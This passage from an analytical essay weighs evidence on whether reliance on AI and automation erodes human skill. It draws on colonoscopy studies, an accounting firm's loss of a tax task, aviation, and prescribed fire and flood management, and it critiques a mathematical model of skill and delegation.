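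*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The Norwegian figures in the table count patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, and the Polish ones count patients with at least one adenoma, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

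| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in the same months | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

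Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI from day to day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

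Lost contact with errors is an unlikely explanation here. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma without AI usually never finds out. AI may draw a box around something she missed, so she sees more of her mistakes than before. Lost practice doesn't explain much either, since the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI.

A third group, Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in their work without it. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. In the wider clinical literature, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

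### An accounting firm that forgot a task

The most detailed study of a whole organisation, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), examines an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. It draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, conducted between 2016 and 2020. The firm used conventional automation that followed programmed tax rules, not the kind of AI tested in the experiments.

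The accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. These lose value each year, and a company may record the loss differently in its accounts and its tax return. For example, a company might buy a machine for €50,000 and in the first year write off €5,000 in its accounts but €12,500 for tax. Somebody has to record the €7,500 difference and follow it for years. Otherwise the figures stop matching, and it becomes hard to find out why.

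In 2008 the firm bought software that did this automatically. It was very reliable. The tax office had often sent back questions about errors and unclear entries, but these nearly stopped. When a question did arrive, one accountant copied the software's suggested reply into her answer. The accountants also stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them.

The firm tried to protect its knowledge by making one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. One recalled that she often stopped listening in the training sessions because the software already handled the topics they covered.

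In 2015 managers, not realising how much the accountants relied on the software, replaced it with a general accounting system that couldn't do the task. The accountant who had taught the others soon left. Some months later, the tax office and clients began to ask why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounts and tax, and some accountants hadn't known anyone needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the software company to correct the figures, and one accountant said it would otherwise have faced sanctions.

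This study comes closest to the argument about absorbed errors. Routine mistakes disappeared, and so did the questions from the tax office that had drawn attention to them. Outsiders were the first to notice the larger mistakes that followed. But the accountants had also stopped practising the task and paying attention, and the interviews can't separate these causes. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software was introduced and had never learned the difficult cases, so some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to learn.

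The researchers also had no test of the accountants' skills from before 2008 and relied on people's memories of events up to a decade earlier. They chose the firm because they came across it during this trouble, so the case shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

The managers withdrew the software although it hadn't failed, and they could have avoided most of the harm by asking the accountants first. The firm recovered. It made training compulsory, and the accountants taught themselves from old files and manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

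Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not compare what the firm gained from the software with what it lost. If the software had saved 1,000 hours of work a year for seven years, and correcting the errors and relearning the task had taken 3,000 hours, the firm would still have saved 4,000 hours. A large fine or the loss of a major client might have left it worse off. Without such figures, the case can't show that automation raised the firm's total losses.

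Two experts apply the lesson to AI in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact* (Athow, 2025). Their warning is an informed opinion based largely on a case that didn't involve modern AI. AI could worsen the problem by covering many more tasks, or ease it, since a chatbot could have taught the accountants what the old software had been doing.

### Junior jobs

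A firm that hires fewer beginners gives fewer people the chance to practise or make mistakes. The evidence on whether AI has reduced junior hiring is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no significant effect on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Both studies predate the much more capable models of 2026.

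Even a large fall in junior hiring would not show that firms will run short of experts. Rohde's account of "capability debt", described earlier, forecasts such a shortage. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) raises a similar concern about Google Summer of Code, a programme that introduces newcomers to open-source software, and argues that AI makes their mentors more important. It will take years of career records to find out whether today's beginners become less capable experts.

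Beginners who do get hired may learn from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that AI raised the number of problems customer-support workers solved per hour by about 15% on average. During AI outages, workers who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it. The AI had suggested replies based on what the best workers wrote, so using it may have served as training.

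But beginners don't always gain. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Lawyers may need experience to tell what is good about the assistant's draft and learn from it.

### Error reports and emergencies

Almost nothing is known about whether AI changes how often staff report errors, and nobody appears to have compared error reports from similar workplaces with and without AI. The accounting firm's experience suggests that AI could reduce reports by preventing errors and the complaints that follow them. The recommendations for reporting channels and correction logs in the previous section are sensible, but they are still proposals.

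There is a little more evidence about failures themselves in software. Google's DORA group, which surveys software teams every year, estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2% decrease in "delivery stability", a measure of how often software changes cause problems and need repair. This association is based on survey answers and concerns frequent, mostly minor failures, so it doesn't show that teams became worse at handling a serious one.

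The best studies of skill in emergencies concern older kinds of automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who kept following the flight in their heads while the automation flew seemed to retain these skills better. This suggests that paying attention matters more than practice with the controls. Again, the study provides little evidence about errors.

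Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). People given more automation performed better while it worked but worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. This is good evidence that relying on automation can make its failures harder to handle, at least in the laboratory.

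Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and didn't find it, as they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Professional training may protect operators in a way that a volunteer's short practice session can't. It is unclear which result applies better to an office worker with an AI assistant, who knows her job but hasn't been trained for the AI's failures.

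### Why a loss of skill need not mean larger losses

People can become less skilled without causing greater harm, provided that they seldom have to work alone. Suppose that doctors at a clinic find adenomas in 28% of patients without AI. With AI they find them in 32%, but after a year of using it they find them in only 22% when it is off. If the AI is off for 2% of patients, the clinic's overall rate is:

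0.98 × 32% + 0.02 × 22% = 31.8%

The clinic does better than before, even though its doctors have become much worse at working without AI. The benefit would disappear if the AI were off for 40% of patients. In the Polish study, it was off for 47% in the later period, but only because the centres were taking part in a trial.

A disaster also requires a single event that does great harm. If the AI fails for a day, the clinic may miss a few adenomas, and doctors may find some of them at the next examination. A plant operator who misreads an emergency may have no chance to correct the mistake. We can't infer from a fall in quiz scores or detection rates how likely such an event is or how much harm it would do.

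On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew put the plane into a stall and didn't recover, and all 228 people on board died. The crash fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who must take over without enough practice.

Flying became far safer, however, as automation spread through cockpits. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that the risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, weather forecasts and accident investigations account for some of this, so the figures don't isolate the effect of automation. But they do show that manual skill can decline while the overall risk of death falls sharply.

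No study appears to have measured whether AI's effect on skill makes rare failures more damaging in actual use, or whether any added damage outweighs AI's benefits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies a gap even in measuring the effect on skill. Experiments can test what people learn, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they could do without AI.

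Measuring rare losses would take a lot of data. In the payments office described earlier, a serious mistake happens once every 20 years on average. If researchers followed ten such offices with AI and ten without it for ten years, they would expect about five serious mistakes in the group without AI. Even if AI doubled that number to ten, they couldn't rule out chance. With 100 offices in each group, they would expect about 50 mistakes without AI and 100 with it, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. An insurer that covers hundreds of similar offices could collect enough claims for such a comparison, as long as it also recorded which offices used AI and how much each mistake cost.

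## Letting small failures happen on purpose

Land managers already let some small fires and floods happen to prevent larger ones. This appears to do more good than harm on average, but a planned fire that escapes can do billions of dollars of damage. The equivalent for AI is to let people do some of the work themselves and make some mistakes. There are good reasons to keep people in practice, and in many jobs they can practise without causing real harm.

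### Fires that crews light

A crew needs a written plan before it lights a prescribed fire. The plan gives the purpose of the burn and its *prescription*, which is the range of weather and fuel conditions in which the burn may go ahead. On the day, the crew lights a small test fire. If that behaves as expected, it lights the rest. If conditions drift outside the prescription, the crew stops lighting and puts the fire out.

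Well over 99% of the US Forest Service's prescribed fires stay under control. The agency lights about 4,500 a year and about seven escape, according to *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. ABC News' *Review of prescribed fires finds gaps in key areas* gives a lower rate, 43 escapes in 50,000 projects between 2012 and 2021.

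Reducing fuel makes later fires milder and also seems to save money. *Wildfire damages and the cost-effective role of forest fuel treatments* (2026), by Frederik Strabo, Calvin Bryan and Matthew Reimer, covers nearly 300 wildfires in 11 western states that reached forest treated with prescribed fire or thinning. The treatments prevented about $2.8 billion of damage, or $3.75 for every dollar spent, according to UC Davis' *Forest Fuel Treatments Reduce Wildfire Spread, Prevent $2.8 Billion in Damage*. Half of the saving came from reduced smoke and about a third from buildings that didn't burn. Prescribed fire limited the spread of wildfires significantly better than thinning alone.

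Prescribed fires also make smoke. Kelp and colleagues estimate that, even counting that smoke, prescribed fires reduced total smoke pollution by 14% on Californian land that wildfires later reached in 2020. The estimate excludes land that no wildfire reached, where the burns made smoke without preventing any that year. The burns were also less effective near homes, where people need protection most.

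### Two escaped burns in New Mexico

On May 4, 2000, staff at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico lit the Cerro Grande fire, which they meant to keep to 360 hectares at most. It burned about 19,000 hectares and did around $1 billion of damage. The National Park Service's Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Board of Inquiry counted 235 destroyed structures in and around the town of Los Alamos.

*Lessons Learned From the Cerro Grande (Los Alamos) Fire* (Hill, 2000) describes a series of mistakes in the prescribed burn at Bandelier. The region was in a three-year drought and the windy season was starting. Four other prescribed fires there had escaped in the previous two weeks. The neighbouring national forest stopped all its burning on the day of the burn, but nobody told the staff at Bandelier. Too few firefighters were on site because the Park Service's instructions for rating the difficulty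 of a burn contained errors. Backup crews took seven to nine hours to arrive because the agencies disagreed about whether such crews were available before a burn became a wildfire.

On May 5, officials declared the fire a wildfire. Crews then lit more fire along its western side to widen a firebreak, because cutting one with bulldozers would have damaged the park. Two days later, strong winds drove the fire out of that area and towards Los Alamos.

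The second accident began on April 6, 2022, in the Santa Fe National Forest. A crew lit the Las Dispensas burn in a watershed that supplies drinking water to about 17,000 people, where a century of fire suppression had made severe fire more likely. They judged the test fire successful at 12:34 p.m. About four hours later, the burn had become the Hermits Peak wildfire. It merged with a second fire, which had smouldered underground through several snowstorms after crews lit log piles in January. The combined fire, the largest wildfire in New Mexico's history, burned more than 137,000 hectares and destroyed at least 160 homes and 900 other structures.

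The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) found that the crew had followed its approved plan. But the forest was much drier than it realised, and earlier thinning and firebreak work had left extra fuel on the ground. Managers also wanted to catch up after two years of delays, and this was a rare day when the crew was available and the forecast looked suitable.

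After Cerro Grande, Hill had recommended outside review of risky plans and a compulsory checklist before lighting a fire. These are sensible remedies for a bad plan or a skipped step, though they help less if everyone follows a plan that looks complete but doesn't match conditions in the forest. The Forest Service review found that training concentrated on writing and carrying out plans, and that few staff could analyse how a fire was likely to behave. Earlier escapes could have revealed this weakness, but the agency's reviews of them varied in format and content, which limited what GAO's auditors could learn about why the fires had escaped.

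Congress set aside $5.45 billion to compensate people for the 2022 fire and the floods that followed it. By June 23, 2026, FEMA had paid out more than $3.51 billion, already more than the $2.8 billion that Strabo and colleagues credit to all the treatments in their study. The two sums don't measure the same things, and treatments can go on preventing damage for years. Still, an estimate of prescribed fire's benefits could be far too high if it leaves out rare escapes.

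Suppose one burn in 100,000 ends as badly as Hermits Peak, at a cost of $5 billion. At 4,500 burns a year, that would happen about once every 22 years. The risk would add $50,000 to the expected cost of each burn, or roughly $400 a hectare for a burn of average size. Burning might still be worthwhile at that price, especially in dry pine forest near a town's water supply. But in 2022 the Forest Service expected to need roughly two to three times as much prescribed fire as before. If the escape rate stayed the same, such disasters would become two to three times as frequent.

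### Fires that crews leave alone

Lightning usually starts a managed fire, and managers let it burn under certain conditions for the health of the forest. This can be part of the progressive suppression described earlier. But managers don't choose when the fire starts, and they may have to contain it through weeks of changing weather.

On July 4, 2025, lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon. Two days later, the park's superintendent chose a strategy called "confine and contain". About a week after the fire began, the weather turned dry and windy, and the fire grew rapidly and destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge, staff housing and more than 100 park structures, according to the Arizona public radio station KNAU (2025). It eventually burned about 59,000 hectares.

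The Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026) lists among its main findings that leaders' roles did not match their expertise and that managers did not readily use tools for predicting the fire. According to the Associated Press' *Federal review blames leadership failures, poor communication for losses at Grand Canyon* (2026), the reviewers called the losses foreseeable and preventable and criticised a delay of several days in using fire retardant.

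These findings are evidence against managing a fire badly, but they don't show that managers should put out every fire. Still, an agency that lacks the staff or training to manage a fire well should count that as part of the risk. The full-suppression policy of 2026 avoids the danger of a badly managed fire but leaves more fuel.

### Room for floods

A town can reduce flood losses without letting in more water by forbidding new houses on land that floods, or by requiring builders to raise them above a certain height. The Florida study mentioned earlier suggests such rules can work. In the earlier example, a levee let the value of property on a floodplain double from $100 million to $200 million, and the great flood destroyed half of it. If the town had limited growth to 20%, the flood would have destroyed $60 million instead of $100 million. Landowners bear much of the cost because they can't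 build, and the town loses whatever the new buildings would have been worth to it. Some of the houses may also be built on another floodplain instead.

A levee *setback* moves the levee away from the river and lets floods spread over the land in between. The water rises less, which reduces pressure on the levee and can lower flood levels upstream and downstream. The Institute for Resilient Infrastructure Systems at the University of Georgia modelled a 1,000-metre setback of a levee on the Missouri River near Brownville, Nebraska. It would reconnect 18% of the protected floodplain with the river. It would also prevent about $10 million of losses a year and provide nearly $4 million in other benefits, such as cleaner water and carbon storage. Over 50 years, the benefits would be about three times the costs.

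Smaller setbacks did less well because building a new levee is expensive however far it moves. The site also suits a setback unusually well, since most of the land is planted with corn and soybeans. In a city, a similar setback could require demolishing whole neighbourhoods. A setback also makes the land behind the new levee safer, which may attract building there unless the town limits it.

The Dutch adopted a similar approach on a national scale. The Rhine and Meuse ran high in 1993 and again in 1995, when about 250,000 people were evacuated. The government had relied on raising dikes, but its Room for the River programme gave the rivers more space at more than 30 sites, at a cost of about €2.3 billion. Engineers moved dikes back, lowered floodplains and dug side channels. At Nijmegen, they moved a dike about 350 metres inland, and some 50 households lost their homes. In the Overdiepse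 Polder, a farming area, they lowered the dike so that the river could flood the fields at very high water, and the farmers who stayed moved to new farmhouses on mounds.

An article on ClimateChangePost, a climate news site, credits the programme with keeping the Dutch Rhine and Meuse safe during recent wet weather that flooded other parts of western Europe. This is weak evidence, because the Netherlands also has high dikes and the old system might also have prevented flooding. The same article reports that the world lost 600,000 square kilometres of fairly natural floodplain between 1992 and 2019, so few places seem to have followed the Dutch example.

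Keeping water off a floodplain can also lower the land. Auerswald and colleagues explain that levees allow people to drain peatland, which then sinks. A later breach would flood it more deeply, so sinking land is the closest flood equivalent to the build-up of fuel in wildfires. Letting water back onto the land could slow the sinking.

The remedies for fire and flood work in different ways:

| Remedy | The small event | What the remedy reduces |
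|---|---|---|
| Prescribed fire | Crews start it | Fuel, and so the hazard |
| Managed fire | Crews let it burn | Fuel, and so the hazard |
| Levee setback | The river floods the land in front of the new levee | Water levels, and exposure on that land |
| Building limits | No change | Exposure |
| Houses on mounds | No change | Vulnerability |

None of the remedies depends mainly on people learning from the small event. Flooding an empty field, for example, gives nobody practice in protecting a home. By contrast, the usual reason for letting people make small mistakes at work is to help them learn or keep a skill. A firm can also limit the damage an AI's failure can do, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000. Like a limit on construction, this rule reduces exposure even if nobody learns anything, provided the person checks the payments properly.

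### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues tried to calculate how much practice people need once they have AI. Their model has two equations. The first describes a person's skill, *H*, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for full competence:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The second describes delegation, *D*, the share of tasks the person hands to AI:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

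The left-hand sides are the rates at which skill and delegation change over time. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | How fast people learn from practice | 0.05 |
| *ε* | A small ability to learn even with no skill | 0.01 |
| *β* | How fast people forget what they delegate | 0.03 |
| *K* | The AI's capability, on the same scale as *H* | Varies |
| *γ* | How strongly people respond when the AI is better than they are | 0.5 |
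| *δ* | How strongly other people's delegation influences them | 0.5 |
| *D̄* | The average delegation of everyone in the group | Varies |

The first term of the skill equation is learning. It grows with existing skill (*H* + *ε*) because people build on what they know, shrinks as they approach full competence (1 − *H*), and depends on the share of work they still do (1 − *D*). The second term is forgetting, which increases with both skill and delegation. At a skill of 0.8, the two terms balance when people delegate about a quarter of their tasks, and their skill falls if they delegate more.

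In the delegation equation, the first term makes people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The second term, social pressure, always increases delegation. Both terms contain (1 − *D*)*D*, so delegation changes slowly when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything. If *K* is 0.9, skill is 0.8 and everyone delegates 10% of their tasks, delegation rises by about 0.9 percentage points in the next step, half from each term.

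Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps. The people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their work. In some runs, the AI randomly became unavailable, so everyone had to work alone for a step. In others, people had to do a fixed share of tasks without AI, and there were also random outages 5% of the time. With the AI's capability at 0.9, skill over the last 20 steps was:

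| Share of time or tasks without AI | Random outages | Planned practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 | 0.159 |
| 5% | 0.160 | – |
| 10% | – | 0.218 |
| 12% | 0.208 | – |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| 25% | 0.346 | – |
| 30% | – | 0.418 |
| 40% | – | 0.528 |

When the AI was down a quarter of the time, final skill was 2.7 times as high as with no outages. Doing one task in five without AI raised final skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305. The benefit is smaller than these ratios suggest, because the simulated people began at 0.8 and lost more than 60% of their skill even when they did one task in five without AI. They stayed above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient, only when they did 40% of their tasks without AI.

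### What the model leaves out

An outage in this model makes people do their own work. The AI never gives a wrong answer, and nobody learns from a mistake, so the results show the value of practice but not of errors. Planned practice helps about as much as a similar amount of random outage. Park and colleagues conclude that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, but in their model a firm could keep the reliable AI and schedule time without it.

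The model also omits harm from outages. A hospital that lost its AI a quarter of the time might injure patients while its doctors' skills improved.

The exact figures deserve little weight. In one scenario in the paper's supplement, outages 5% of the time result in a skill of about 0.35, more than double the figure in the main results. The estimates of how fast people forget are also doubtful. One comes from the Turkish maths experiment, where students with AI probably never learned the material, rather than forgetting it. Another comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, where the patients or the doctors' attention may have changed.

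The most alarming prediction is that skill collapses once the AI's capability passes a threshold of about 0.85. In the simulations, skill stayed above 0.8 when capability was below 0.8, but fell to 0.594 at a capability of 0.85 and to 0.162 at 0.9. Park and colleagues measure capability by dividing an AI's score on professional tests by an expert's score. By that measure, GPT-4 was past the threshold in March 2023.

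Nobody has tested whether such a threshold exists, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. In the equations, full skill and full dependence are both stable whenever capability is below 1, so both the outcome and the threshold depend on where people start. If the simulated people had started with more skill or delegated less, the collapse would probably have come at a higher capability.

The claim that lost skill is almost impossible to recover doesn't follow from the equations. If the AI disappears, *D* is zero and the skill equation becomes:

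d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)

Solving it for a person who starts with no skill gives the time needed to reach any level *H*:

*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*)/(*ε*(1 − *H*))] / (*α*(1 + *ε*))

With *ε* at 0.01, reaching a skill of 0.5 takes about 4.6/*α* steps, or 92 steps when *α* is 0.05. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps, or 1/(*αε*). That formula uses the very slow rate at which a complete beginner learns, but in the model learning speeds up as skill grows. Another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which is much closer to the correct figure of 92.

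In this model, people take about as long to regain a skill as to lose it. If they delegate everything, their skill takes 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. Without AI, it takes 82 steps to return to 0.8. This contradicts the paper's claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegating.

People can still get stuck, because they keep delegating as long as the AI is available and better than they are. Relearning could also be harder in real life than in the model, for example if everyone who could teach the skill has retired. The accounting firm described earlier could at least relearn its task from old files and manuals.

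### Ways to keep people in practice

Pilots can turn off the autopilot and fly by hand, and Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends doing this more during quiet parts of a flight. Like the prescription for a planned burn, choosing a quiet time makes a mistake less likely to get out of hand. Hand-flying alone may not be enough, though, because the pilots in the simulator study mentioned earlier had more trouble with mental tasks than with the controls.

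Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. If that seemed laughable, she wrote, they needed a simulator. An office can similarly switch off its AI for a day, so that staff practise their jobs and managers find out whether they can still do them unaided. Armed forces also train to work without equipment such as satellite navigation.

A simulator lets people face emergencies too dangerous to create in real life. Airline pilots can practise an engine failure just after take-off, and nuclear operators can practise a leak in the cooling system. Good simulators are expensive to build, and training in them takes staff away from their normal work. As Bainbridge pointed out, simulators also can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of.

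AI can also give hints instead of answers, as the tutor in the Turkish experiment did. Working from hints takes longer, which is reasonable for an apprentice, but a nurse who needs the right dose immediately should get the answer.

Showing people the errors that AI has caught does less harm than letting those errors through. At the end of a week, a clerk could see the three most serious mistakes that the AI corrected in her work, each with a short explanation. She might ignore a longer list, as Therac-25 operators ignored the machine's frequent error messages. She would learn about her own mistakes from this weekly review but get little practice at handling them, and she wouldn't see the errors that the AI misses.

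People can learn about AI failures by looking for planted errors, even when real failures are very rare. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then show the screener whether she spotted them. An office could plant a few wrong payments among those the AI has approved, and block them automatically if the clerk lets them through. This might make clerks suspicious of correct payments and slow the office down, so a firm would have to experiment to find the right number to plant.

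These measures preserve different things:

| Measure | Practice in doing the work | Contact with one's own errors | Experience of AI failures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work at quiet times | Yes | Yes | No | Slower work and some real errors |
| A day without AI | Yes | Yes | Only outages | Slower work and some real errors |
| Simulator | Yes | Yes | Only those its designers thought of | Equipment and staff time |
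| Hints | Some | Yes | No | Slower work |
| Showing caught errors | No | Yes | No | A little time |
| Planted errors | Only in checking | Missed checks only | Yes | Time and false alarms |

Nobody appears to have compared all of these measures in the same workplace. The studies discussed earlier support hints for students and harmless errors in training, but they don't show that any of the measures prevents rare disasters at work.

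### What practice costs and who pays

In the payments office described earlier, clerks make 500 routine mistakes a year at $200 each, and AI catches 95% of them. If the clerks work without AI one day in five, another 95 mistakes get through each year, costing $19,000. Before the AI arrived, serious mistakes cost the office $20,000 a year on average. These practice days are therefore unlikely to pay for themselves unless reliance on AI has made serious mistakes much more expensive.

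The office can avoid most of this cost by having the AI check the day's payments after the clerks finish but before any money leaves. The clerks still do the work and find out what they got wrong, but no supplier receives the wrong amount. The clerks do get less done, however. Park and colleagues assume that people get about 20% less done on a day without AI, so one such day in five reduces the week's output by 4%. If the AI doubles a clerk's output, the loss is 10%.

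Practice is easier to justify in the control room from the earlier example, where a very rare accident has an expected cost of $500,000 a year. A simulator programme that costs $50,000 a year would pay for itself if it made the accident 10% less likely. Letting these operators learn from real mistakes would be too dangerous, because even one could cause the accident.

When failures are allowed for the sake of practice, the harm often falls on someone other than the person practising. In the earlier clinic example, doctors found adenomas in 32% of patients when they used AI, but in only 22% when they worked without it after a year of relying on it. If the clinic switched the AI off for one patient in five, then among 1,000 patients, about 20 would leave with an adenoma that the doctors would otherwise have found. Those patients would be put at risk for the doctors' practice, probably without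 knowing it. The doctors could practise on recordings of old examinations instead, and the AI could show them what they missed.

Fire and flood management raise the same problem. The New Mexico residents whose homes burned didn't choose to light the fires, and some were still waiting for compensation more than three years later. Room for the River protected cities partly by moving farmers and other residents. Such policies may reduce total losses, but the people they harm should have a say and receive prompt compensation. A firm that lets its trainees make real mistakes owes its customers something similar.

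A simulation can often replace a real mistake if the purpose is to teach somebody a skill. The trainee has to take it seriously and get accurate feedback, and the simulated problem has to resemble the real one. The game described earlier, which led farmers to buy more insurance, suggests that even a simple simulation can change what people do. A simulation can't lower a river, though, and it can't replace a prescribed fire, because it removes no fuel.

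Simulations are less useful for finding weaknesses that nobody knows about. Netflix looks for these with a program called Chaos Monkey, which randomly shuts down some of its working servers, usually during office hours, when engineers can fix any problems. If the accounting firm had similarly switched off its tax software for a week while the supplier was still on hand, managers would have learned that their accountants could no longer do the task, and they could have turned the software back on.
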